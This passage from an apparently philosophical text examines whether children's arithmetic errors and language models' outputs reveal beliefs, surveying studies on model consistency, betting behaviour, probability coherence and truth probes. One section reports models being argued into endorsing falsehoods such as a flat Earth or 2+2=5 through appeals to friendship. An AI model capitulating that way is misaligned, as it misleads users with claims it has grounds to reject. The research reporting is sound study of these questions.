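If neuroscientists found a single state in Hana's brain that was active on all these occasions, that wouldn't count against her having the belief. It would be very strange if finding the state that realizes her belief showed that she had no belief. Bennett's rival explanation is a simple rule connecting one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement, and a brain state with many different causes and effects isn't a rule of that sort.

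### 1,300 subtraction tests

Stich thought that the boy at the lemonade stand was simply bad at sums. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton found a way to specify exactly how a child goes wrong. Collins (1978), in *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning*, describes their program, BUGGY, which represents the whole method of adding or subtracting as a network of smaller procedures. Brown and Burton modelled a child's systematic error as a "bug", a change to one or more of these procedures.

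Collins gives the example of a child who gets 41 + 9 and 216 + 13 right but thinks that 328 + 917 = 1,345. The child adds 8 and 7 to make 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Next, 2 + 1 plus the carried 1 makes 4. Then 3 + 9 makes 12, but the child adds the same carried 1 again and writes 13. Someone who spots this mistake can predict that the child will answer 1,361 for 446 + 815 and 700 for 201 + 399. Collins suggests that a child might do this by counting carries on her fingers and forgetting to fold them down.

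Brown and Burton used BUGGY to analyse a subtraction test taken by 1,300 pupils in grades four to six, who are usually between nine and twelve years old. About 40% of the pupils used an essentially correct procedure and about 40% made systematic errors. The other 20% made errors that looked random to the program. These were the most common bugs:

| What the pupil does | Example | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
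| Changes a 0 to 9 when borrowing from it, but doesn't go on to borrow from the next column | 103 − 45 = 158 | 107 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 253 − 118 = 145 | 54 |
| Writes the bottom digit when the top one is 0, and skips a 0 when borrowing | 204 − 25 = 129 | 34 |

About one pupil in 24 therefore made Hana's mistake. Collins adds that one bug in a basic step can cause more wrong answers than several bugs elsewhere, so a test score is a poor guide to how much a child has misunderstood.

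Brown and VanLehn (1980) point out in *Repair Theory* that when we say a child has a bug, we predict the exact digits of her wrong answers, not just which sums she'll get wrong. They attribute a bug only if it generates the answers to an entire test, which makes it unlikely that they are reading a pattern into random mistakes. They distinguish bugs from slips, in which a child does something she didn't intend to do.

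Still, a large enough catalogue of bugs will contain something to fit many sets of answers. Brown and VanLehn, in *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, call their own catalogue an "ad hoc theory" because they deliberately described the bugs in the most open-ended language they could find. The best safeguard against a spurious fit is to predict the child's answers to new sums. According to Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, programs that use such catalogues also failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

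### Is a procedure only a sketch of a mechanism?

Hana's procedure lists steps without mentioning the neurons that carry them out, and some philosophers think this makes it incomplete.

In "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as a set of things and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change from start to finish. One of their examples is how a signal passes between nerve cells. A sac inside one cell merges with the cell's membrane and releases a chemical, which drifts across a gap and attaches to receptors on the next cell. According to *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument*, the received but disputed view is that explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic.

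Psychologists often explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones, as Brown and Burton did with subtraction. Philosophers call this functional analysis. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, with some of the structure left out. For example, "Compare the digits, then take the smaller from the larger" doesn't specify what does the comparing. Once we fill in such gaps, we have a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a summary of the paper, Piccinini concludes that psychological explanation isn't autonomous, because psychologists describe aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscientists do.

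Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, distinguishes three claims: that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are the same kind of explanation, that functional analysis is one form of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory until someone completes them. He argues that both explain by using idealised models, which fits the first claim. But idealised models leave things out on purpose. The London Underground map, for example, leaves out the distances between stations, and adding them wouldn't make it easier to use. So someone could accept the first two claims and still reject the third.

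*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* makes a related complaint, that Piccinini and Craver rely on claims about what functional analyses *should* be. Perhaps psychologists ought to pay more attention to the brain, but it doesn't follow that their current explanations are incomplete.

*Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the dispute may depend on what a task is. If the nature of a task is independent of any mechanism, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation. It seems plausible that subtraction is such a task, because arithmetic makes 45 the wrong answer to 93 − 58 whatever is going on in a child's head.

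But which steps Hana follows does depend on what is going on in her head. She might compare 3 with 8 and take the smaller from the larger, or she might have memorised that 3 and 8 are 5 apart and never compare them. She would write the same answers either way, though the two methods, like Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally, might differ in how long they take. If we say that she compares the digits, we make a claim about her mechanism that could be false. Piccinini and Craver are right about that much. They would also be right, but trivially, if *any* list of steps counted as a description of a mechanism.

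Someone who thinks that psychology is autonomous therefore has to say what happens when psychology and neuroscience disagree. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* raises the question of how much psychological and neural models can differ in the causal structure they describe. Suppose the best psychological model has Hana reaching her answers in two steps, but neuroscientists find that her brain does everything in one. The model needs correcting if it is meant to describe what causes her answers. If it is only meant to predict them, it may be fine as it is, but then it doesn't explain how she reaches them.

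### Behaviour before circuits

John Krakauer and colleagues argued in "Neuroscience Needs Behavior" (2017) that scientists should analyse a behaviour carefully before they look for the circuits behind it. If an animal can no longer do something after an experimenter switches off certain neurons, those neurons were necessary for it, but we still don't know what they were doing. David Marr had made a similar point when he argued that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

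Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how misleading such experiments can be by trying them on a simulation of an old video-game chip. They removed about 3,500 transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other games. It would be absurd to call these the *Donkey Kong* transistors because, as Jonas and Kording point out, they probably did something much simpler, such as helping to add numbers, which only that game happened to need at that point.

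A neuroscientist who scanned Priya, Leo and Hana while they worked out 93 − 58 would face a similar difficulty. She might find three patterns of brain activity, but with only one answer to explain, she couldn't tell which differences mattered. Once she gave them 84 − 57, she would know to look for a difference in how they borrow. This is compatible with Piccinini and Craver's view, since they could agree that neuroscientists have to know what a mechanism does before they can fill in its parts.

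Friedman and Duede apply Krakauer's argument to language models. They use Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Hana might accept that 93 − 58 = 45 because her teacher said so and she wants to finish her homework. A brain state that stood for "45" and guided her pencil wouldn't by itself show whether she believed it. To test that, we could offer her a large prize for the right answer, or ask her to count out 93 beans and take away 58. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to respond to the evidence.

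### What kind of thing is Hana's procedure?

The procedure that explains Hana's answers is functional. It specifies the order of the steps, given the digits on the page, and she could carry it out in her head, on her fingers or with a pile of counters. BUGGY could carry it out too. So the arguments against belief also apply to the procedure. Kim could say that neurons alone move her pencil. And if the only evidence for the procedure were a single answer of 33, saying that she wrote 33 because she follows it would be as empty as the sleeping pill explanation. Someone who rejects beliefs on these grounds but accepts procedures is inconsistent. If they reject procedures as well, they have only neurons left to explain her answers, and nobody can yet predict from a child's neurons that she will write 33.

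Hana's subtraction procedure and her belief about 93 − 58 support different predictions. We can predict from the procedure, but not from the belief, that she will write 33 for 84 − 57. We need the belief to predict that she will complain if she pays 93p for something costing 58p and the shopkeeper gives her 35p change.

Hana may also have a belief *about* the procedure. Brown and VanLehn say that bugs seem to reflect "mistaken beliefs about the skill". If Hana tells a friend that you always take the smaller digit from the larger, and corrects his work by that rule, it's natural to say she believes it. If she follows the rule without being able to state or defend it, the procedure may be just a habit.

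Real children are often less consistent than Hana. VanLehn (1990), quoted in *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, reports that pupils switch back and forth between bugs. He explains that a pupil's procedure can be stable but incomplete, so that she gets stuck on certain sums and has to improvise. Another child, who has never learned to borrow, might get stuck on 84 − 57 when she reaches 4 − 7. On Monday she might swap the digits and answer 33, and on Tuesday she might write 0 in the units column and answer 30. On VanLehn's account, she had no settled view about what to do when the top digit is smaller, and the rest of her method stayed the same. Someone who saw only her answers might think that she had changed her mind about how to subtract, or that she held two conflicting beliefs about it.

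## Do language models behave consistently enough to be credited with beliefs?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large amount of text. It replies to a prompt by predicting one word after another, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Like VanLehn's pupils, the same model can give one answer to a question today and a different one tomorrow, so it isn't obvious that it believes either.

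Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's (2025) version of the interpretationist test for belief. On this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. We can apply this test without knowing how the model works inside. But a model that contradicted itself often enough would fail it, and the test sets no threshold for "well enough".

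### Quasi-belief

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to set aside the question of whether language models really believe anything. A system quasi-believes P if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. Suppose a model helping to write a program keeps using commands that only work on Linux. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings have beliefs can still agree that the model quasi-believes the program is for Linux, and can correct it by saying that the program is for Windows.

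Chalmers considers the objection that language models are too unstable, or too unlike us, to have even quasi-beliefs. He replies that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to begin. A model can have many quasi-beliefs while lacking them on subjects where its answers are inconsistent. For example, the model Schwitzgebel tried could have a quasi-belief about the capital of France but none about which element is two to the right of manganese.

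This seems right, because the model's confusion about manganese doesn't make its answers about Paris any harder to predict. But Chalmers doesn't say in his reply how large the core is. The word "quasi-belief" might also lead us to expect too much. If a colleague believes a program is for Linux, we expect her to say so, test it on a Linux machine and warn a customer who uses Windows. A model might do two of these but not the third, and we can only find out by checking.

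### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder checked nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, which is small and weak, to the much more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- Kidney disease. The model reads a patient's profile, taken from an American health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a game from the point of view of one innocent player. The unknown is whether a certain other player is a werewolf.
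- Social science. The model reads a description of a survey experiment with two conditions. The unknown is whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

They asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely the unknown was, and the model had to answer with a number, a phrase such as "somewhat likely", or a choice between five ranges. The other 13 called for a decision. One simply asked, for instance, whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four decisions in three ways each. The patient questions included these:

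- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one point if not.

Someone who cares only about the average result should treat these three questions alike. A bet that wins *r* points with probability *p* and otherwise loses one has an expected gain of *pr* − (1 − *p*). This is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1), which is one third for *r* = 2. Smolin and Wilder also used *r* = 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

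They then supposed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. For each decision *j*, they assumed that:

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where βⱼ > 0 and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The constant βⱼ controls how sharply the model switches from no to yes as *z* rises. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. For example, if αⱼ is 4.16 and βⱼ is 3, the model says yes about 8% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when *z* is 0.2, and about 95% of the time when *z* is 0.4. Smolin and Wilder assume that when a question asks for a probability, the answers scatter around *z* itself, which is why we can read *z* as a probability.

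### Why the link between belief and action has to be simple

If any link between *z* and the answers were allowed, one number could fit any set of answers. Suppose a model answers the 13 decision questions by tossing a coin and gets yes, no, yes, yes and so on. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, these answers can be stored as *z* = 0.1011…. The rule "answer yes to question *j* if the *j*th decimal digit of *z* is 1" then reproduces every answer. But *z* is no more a belief than the forty fragments that could be made to fit a coin-tosser's answers.

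The formula rules out this trick because βⱼ is positive, so a higher *z* makes yes more likely on every question. If the model is more likely to screen Mr Ahmed than Mrs Brown on one question, it should be more likely to screen him on the others too, a pattern that random answers won't follow.

Smolin and Wilder also tested the formula on new cases. They used about 80% of the cases to choose the constants. For each remaining case, they estimated *z* from some of the model's answers and predicted the rest. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves in place of the formula, hardly improved the predictions.

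### What they found

One measure was concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly rank two cases in which the model gave different answers to a question. Guessing would score 0.5. The other was R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

The most capable models had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95 and an R² of 60% to 90%. Weak models scored much lower on both. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers combined.

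They also ran a harder test, in which they chose the constants using two of the three domains and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three ways of presenting a decision. Predictions for the best models were still good, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but predictions for the weaker models got significantly worse.

This looks like a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because 500 values of *z* and a few dozen constants capture much of what a strong model says in its 8,000 answers in each domain.

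Smolin and Wilder illustrate the effects of wording with three models. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to switching from no to yes at the threshold in the instructions, regardless of how they presented the decision. Qwen3 32B was less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent question about costs. Such effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

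Even so, Smolin and Wilder think it can be useful to describe the weaker models as having degrees of belief, because their answers to differently worded questions tend to rise and fall together. The models don't seem to convert a belief into a probability and then apply the stated rule, but they may still rank one claim as more likely than another without being able to give an exact probability for either.

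The experiment covers only single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They also warn against assuming that models form beliefs, or respond to evidence, in the way people do. They discarded cases in which they couldn't read all 16 answers, including 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. But they discarded none for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the discarded cases can't explain why that model did well.

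A short program could calculate a patient's risk from the profile, compare it with the threshold in each question and score almost perfectly. Few people would say that this program believed the patient was sick. It can't do anything with the result except answer these questions, so it does little better than the thermostat on Bennett's unity condition. The language models provide stronger evidence of belief because they also do well at Werewolf and social science, and because the same constants work across domains. Breadth is therefore an important part of the evidence, but three domains are a fairly small sample of what people ask models about.

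The models also received the whole case each time, with instructions to reason before answering. So the results may show only that a model reaches much the same judgement whenever it considers a patient, not that it has a standing belief about her in between. People also often form a judgement only when they consider a case, as a doctor does on first reading a patient's notes.

### Turning down a good bet

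Smolin and Wilder ask what we should conclude if a model gives an event a probability of 60% but refuses a bet on it at 2:1. For each point staked, the expected gain from accepting is:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

The model therefore gave up an average of 0.8 points by refusing the bet. If its goal is to get as many points as possible, its refusal doesn't fit its report. But it could be averse to losses. For that to explain the refusal, losing one point would have to matter more than one and a half times as much as gaining two, which is a strong aversion but not an absurd one. The model might also have misunderstood the bet, or reached a different estimate when it considered the case again.

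One refusal can't distinguish these explanations, but a series of bets can help. Imagine two models that each report the following probabilities and receive a 2:1 bet each time:

| Reported probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | declines | accepts |
| 30% | declines | declines |
| 50% | declines | accepts |
| 60% | declines | declines |
| 80% | accepts | declines |
| 95% | accepts | accepts |

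Both models turn down the bet at 60%. Model A seems to accept bets only above some point between 60% and 80%, although it should accept any bet above a third to maximise its points. We can predict what it will do at 90%, which gives us a reason to attribute to it a degree of belief and an unusual caution about betting. Model B's reports don't seem to guide its bets, and we can't predict what it will do at 90%. We would need other evidence before saying that either its reports or its bets expressed a belief.

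### Do models act on the probabilities they report?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this with four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They ran DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on 200 cases per task, five times over. In one conversation, a model reported the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

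Their main test is whether a model's report includes all the relevant information its decision depends on. Suppose a model reports a 20% chance of heart disease for each of a hundred patients, but diagnoses it in thirty of them. If ten of those thirty have heart disease, and so do ten of the other seventy, the diagnoses reflect information about who is sick that the reports leave out. A general reluctance to diagnose can't explain this, because it should affect all hundred patients equally.

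All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues compared how well they could predict who was sick from the model's report alone and from its report and decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for the other models. For DeepSeek R1 and the version of GPT-5 that reasoned least, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no improvement.

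They also tested whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations, and in six others they didn't clearly move the wrong way. The remaining combination, Llama 4 Scout on fever, failed the test outright.

The failures in the main test don't necessarily mean that the models lack beliefs. If a doctor rounds her estimates to the nearest 10% before reporting them, but acts on her unrounded opinion, her decisions will also contain information that her reports leave out. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating the reported probability as an imperfect measurement of *z*. They found that the decisions of highly capable models revealed little about the truth beyond *z* itself. Passing the test wouldn't prove much by itself either. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a system that reports random numbers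 and acts at random would pass the test of whether its reports are complete, because its decisions contain no information for the reports to leave out.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger gaps, but with older models. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and three smaller open models. They measured each model's confidence either by asking for it or from the probability the model gave each possible answer. In one experiment, they then gave each model $100 to bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, told it the going odds and instructed it to bet in line with its beliefs.

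No model, in any condition, bet more than 79% of the time on the side its confidence favoured. The GPT models chose that side less than half the time. If models changed their minds when they saw the odds, that could explain only part of these results. A model that thinks an event has a 70% chance and learns that the market odds imply 20% could sensibly revise its estimate to 40%. It should then bet less, but still bet that the event will happen, because its estimate is still above the market's.

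Another possibility is that the models bet on whichever outcome they thought more likely. Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance and the market gives it 20%. The bet on "yes" is good value, even though "no" is more likely. Someone who bet on "no" would have made a mistake about betting, but her opinion about the event might be stable. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so this doesn't rule out the mistake. The models' choices of side were very similar whether Pal and colleagues told them to value money in direct proportion or with diminishing returns. So the bets weren't random, even though they often didn't match the reports.

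In their other experiments, Pal and colleagues offered the models a search tool to use when unsure, or told them that an answer was wrong. The models generally searched more when they were less confident and were more willing to give up answers they were unsure of, but both relationships were only moderate. Two of the smaller models showed practically no relationship between confidence and searching on one measure. Models that were better at a task tended to be more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.51. Consistency was only weakly related to how accurate a model's confidence was, with a correlation of 0.17, though seven models aren't enough to measure this precisely.

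*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes how language models respond to penalties for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering is worthwhile only when you are more than 90% confident. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to when they were wrong, but they mostly kept answering when they should have declined.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

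A model's reported probabilities can also conflict with each other. Suppose it says that a patient has a 10% chance of being ill, and that a certain test is positive for 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones. If the test comes back positive, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that she is ill:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

If the model now gives 60%, its answers are incoherent. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for models to take account of new evidence. Its measure, the information processing gap, is how far an update departs from Bayes' theorem. Some methods came close to the theorem, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the models had learned.

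The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities described the world poorly. If the test in the example is really positive for 95% of ill people and 5% of healthy ones, the right answer is about 68%. The model's answer of 60% contradicts its own figures but is closer to the truth than the answer they imply. Its behaviour may then make more sense if we attribute a belief to it that differs from the probabilities it reported.

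Models can also be incoherent in simpler judgements. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities a model gives in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to one. Within one conversation, stronger models are mostly coherent, possibly because they can see their earlier answers and fit later ones to them. A person would also find it easier to make her estimates add up if she wrote them on one sheet of paper.

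*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports widespread violations of the law of total probability in language models' estimates. If a model estimates that 40% of a town's voters are under fifty, and that half of them and a tenth of the rest support a policy, it should put overall support at 26%. Combining a model's estimates for the separate groups tended to give better answers than asking it about the whole population.

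Yamin and colleagues ran a similar check on the models in their medical study. No model was consistently the best, and the models whose decisions matched their reports didn't necessarily give reports that were consistent with each other. This makes sense, because someone can act on each of her estimates without comparing them. Tom, for example, could take both of his losing bets on tomorrow's weather because he was acting on his credences.

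More capable models may still do better at this. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely, at least among models trained only to predict text. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models' mistakes resembled the systematic ones people make, so this kind of incoherence would also count against many human beliefs.

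### Talking a model out of arithmetic

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) set a very different standard. They ask whether models have beliefs so central that they will keep them even when they can't answer an argument against them. For example, a person who loses a debate with a clever sceptic doesn't normally stop believing that two and two make four.

They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. A user tried to persuade each model that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landings were fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5. Without offering any real evidence, the user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model couldn't know anything because it had only learned from data, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised the way it was arguing.

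All the models eventually either endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement. Appeals to friendship were enough to make the older ones give way, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and rejected the user's premises. They gave way only after longer arguments about whether they could trust their own reasoning.

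Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as having given way if it did so at least once. They don't report how often this happened, so a model that gave way once would get the same result as one that gave way every time. They also didn't try the same arguments on people, some of whom might well say that the Earth was flat just to end the conversation.

The models might also have been playing along. Sokol and colleagues left out answers that were openly hypothetical, but they accept that a model could play along without saying so. To test this, we could ask a model that has just agreed that the Earth is flat to plan the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it sends the plane across the far south of the Pacific, it's still using the information that the Earth is round. When GPT-4o gave in, it went on to describe a sun that circles above us like a lamp,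 but it could have done so either because it had really changed its mind or because it was making up a story to please the user.

Even a real change of mind wouldn't show that the model had no belief beforehand, since people can be talked out of things they believe. The study concerns core beliefs, which survive almost any argument, whereas Chalmers requires only a core of consistency that makes the model's behaviour interpretable. A model that always says the Earth is round, except after prolonged manipulation, could easily meet his condition.

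### Different models or different standards?

These studies probably disagree partly because they tested different models. Smolin and Wilder found a steady improvement from weak models to strong ones. In the medical study, Llama 4 Scout left the most out of its reports, and the newer models in Sokol and colleagues' study were harder to persuade. Pal and colleagues found the largest gaps between reports and actions, and none of their seven models was among the nine that Smolin and Wilder tested. But capability doesn't explain everything, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

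The standards also differ widely. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis lets each question have its own constants, so Model A would do well despite turning down so many good bets. It would also satisfy Yamin and colleagues' requirement that decisions follow reports in a consistent direction. But it would do badly by Pal and colleagues' standard, which compares each bet with the best one. A model with incoherent probabilities could pass all three tests, as long as it acted on each probability separately. And a perfectly coherent model could fail Sokol and colleagues' test by changing its mind in response to a bad argument.

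However, this lenient standard only partly explains Smolin and Wilder's good results for the strongest models. Those models also did well when differently worded questions had to share the same constants, and GPT-5.6 Terra usually switched close to the threshold in its instructions. If it did equally well on Pal and colleagues' forecasting bets, that would suggest that their results were largely due to using older models. If it bet against its own reports, that would show that its consistency about kidney patients doesn't extend to betting on the news.

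By Goldstein and Lederman's test, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts what it does, so incoherent probabilities matter only when they make the system harder to predict. An interpretationist therefore has good reason to say that the strongest models have beliefs about the cases Smolin and Wilder gave them. She can often say that a weaker model thinks one patient is more likely to be ill than another, but not that it gives either patient a specific probability of being ill, such as 60%.

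## What do the internal states of language models show about belief?

An interpretationist can credit GPT-5.6 Terra with the belief that a patient is probably ill because doing so predicts its answers. A representationalist also requires an inner state that represents the patient as ill and helps to produce the answers. We can hardly ever check for such a state in people, but researchers with access to a language model's network can record every number in it while it processes a sentence, change some of them and run it again. Ramsey, Stich and Garon left it to their critics to find separate beliefs hidden in a network's activity, and many researchers are now trying to do roughly that.

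### How a truth probe works

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. The activations for the last token of "Paris is in France" can therefore carry information about the whole sentence.

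A probe is a small, separate program that tries to work out something about the sentence from the activations alone. To train a truth probe, researchers:

1. Collect sentences that are clearly true or clearly false.
2. Run each one through the model and save the activations, h, from one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Give each activation a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability that the sentence is true: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w·h = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ.
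4. Adjust the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The language model itself doesn't change.
5. Test the probe on sentences that it wasn't trained on.

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a sentence's activations lie. If the activations for true sentences generally lie further along it than those for false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

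*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations, not that the model uses it. A radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, even though the child doesn't use her bones to know how old she is. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) points out that researchers have to change the activations to find out whether a model relies on them. In one experiment it describes, erasing information about whether a noun was singular or plural made a model worse at choosing the right verb form, so the model had been using that information.

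Sometimes a model carries information but hardly uses it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes two models that make recommendations. The researchers changed the beliefs they had decoded and checked whether the recommendations changed to match. The changes had a clear effect in one model (a balanced accuracy of 0.77), but the result in the other was close to chance (0.52). Even in the first model, the researchers could decode the belief from some upper layers where changing it had no effect. Changing it at a single token and layer also had no effect, so they had to edit many places together. A small edit can therefore fail even when the model uses the information, because the same information is present elsewhere in the model.

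### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an inner state is enough like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Three of them correspond roughly to parts of the functional role:

| Standard | What it requires | Nearest part of the role |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on subjects the model should know about | Perception and evidence |
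| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence | Inference |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works on different subjects | None |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to output | Action and assertion |

The match is loosest for accuracy, because beliefs are supposed to come from evidence, and evidence can mislead. If someone trained a model on a library of false books, it would acquire false beliefs in the normal way. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, but they think this is much harder to test, and that true beliefs better explain why models are so successful. They compare their standard to Davidson's principle of charity. When we interpret a stranger, we start with simple matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, rather than with monetary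 policy. This is a sensible way to find a belief-like state, but once we have found one, we should count its false readings as beliefs too.

Uniformity mainly benefits researchers. If truth had a different direction for every subject, they couldn't use a probe trained on statements about cities to find out what a model believes about job applicants. Lewis provides another reason to want uniformity, since he treated belief as a single state. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model without uniformity might still track what is true, but they wouldn't say it had a single belief-like representation.

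Their example of use resembles the one about Nora. Someone tells a model that it's raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. The experimenter then shifts its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and asks again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. This test faces the same difficulty that Gene posed for the behaviourists, because a model that wanted the user to get wet would also need to know what umbrellas are for.

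### One truth direction or several?

Early probes met the standard of accuracy but not coherence. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very good at telling true sentences from false ones in their collection. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences first didn't solve the problem. In a list of uncontroversial facts, many properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners, and a probe can detect any of them instead of truth.

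Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found better evidence later that year. They asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its activations along a candidate truth direction, and checked whether it became more likely to answer "True" or "False". This tested whether the model used the direction, as well as whether a probe could classify statements accurately. They also tested probes on subjects outside their training data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares those results with how well a classifier could do if it saw only the wording of the sentences. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% from wording alone. So the probes must have detected something that the two kinds of statement have in common.

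But the probes did much worse when Marks and Tegmark trained them only on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and tested them on sentences of the form "x is smaller than y". Accuracy was 7% for a model with 13 billion weights and 55% for one with 70 billion. Predicting from the wording alone scored 0%, presumably because a sentence that begins with a big number is usually true if it continues "is larger than" and false if it continues "is smaller than". A score of 7% is far worse than guessing, so the smaller model's probe had found a real pattern other than truth.

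In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained reversals of this kind by proposing two directions. One, G, separates true sentences from false ones in general. The other, P, also separates them, but points the opposite way for negated sentences. Leaving out everything else the activations encode, we can write:

h ≈ τG + τsP

Here τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that a model had only two activations, with G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2). A probe trained on affirmative sentences might then use the weights (1, 2), and one trained on both kinds might use (1, 0). A positive score means "true":

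| Sentence | Activations | Score from the first probe | Score from the second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe gets every affirmative sentence right and every negated one wrong. In effect, it detects whether Paris is associated with the country, regardless of the "not".

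*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in the early layers of language models. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were almost perfect from the fourth layer on, but between the fourth and tenth layers they ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, they worked for both. Perhaps the model links Paris with France before it processes the effect of "not" on the sentence. If so, a researcher who looks only at the early layers will find what looks like contradictory belief when the model has only partly processed the sentence.

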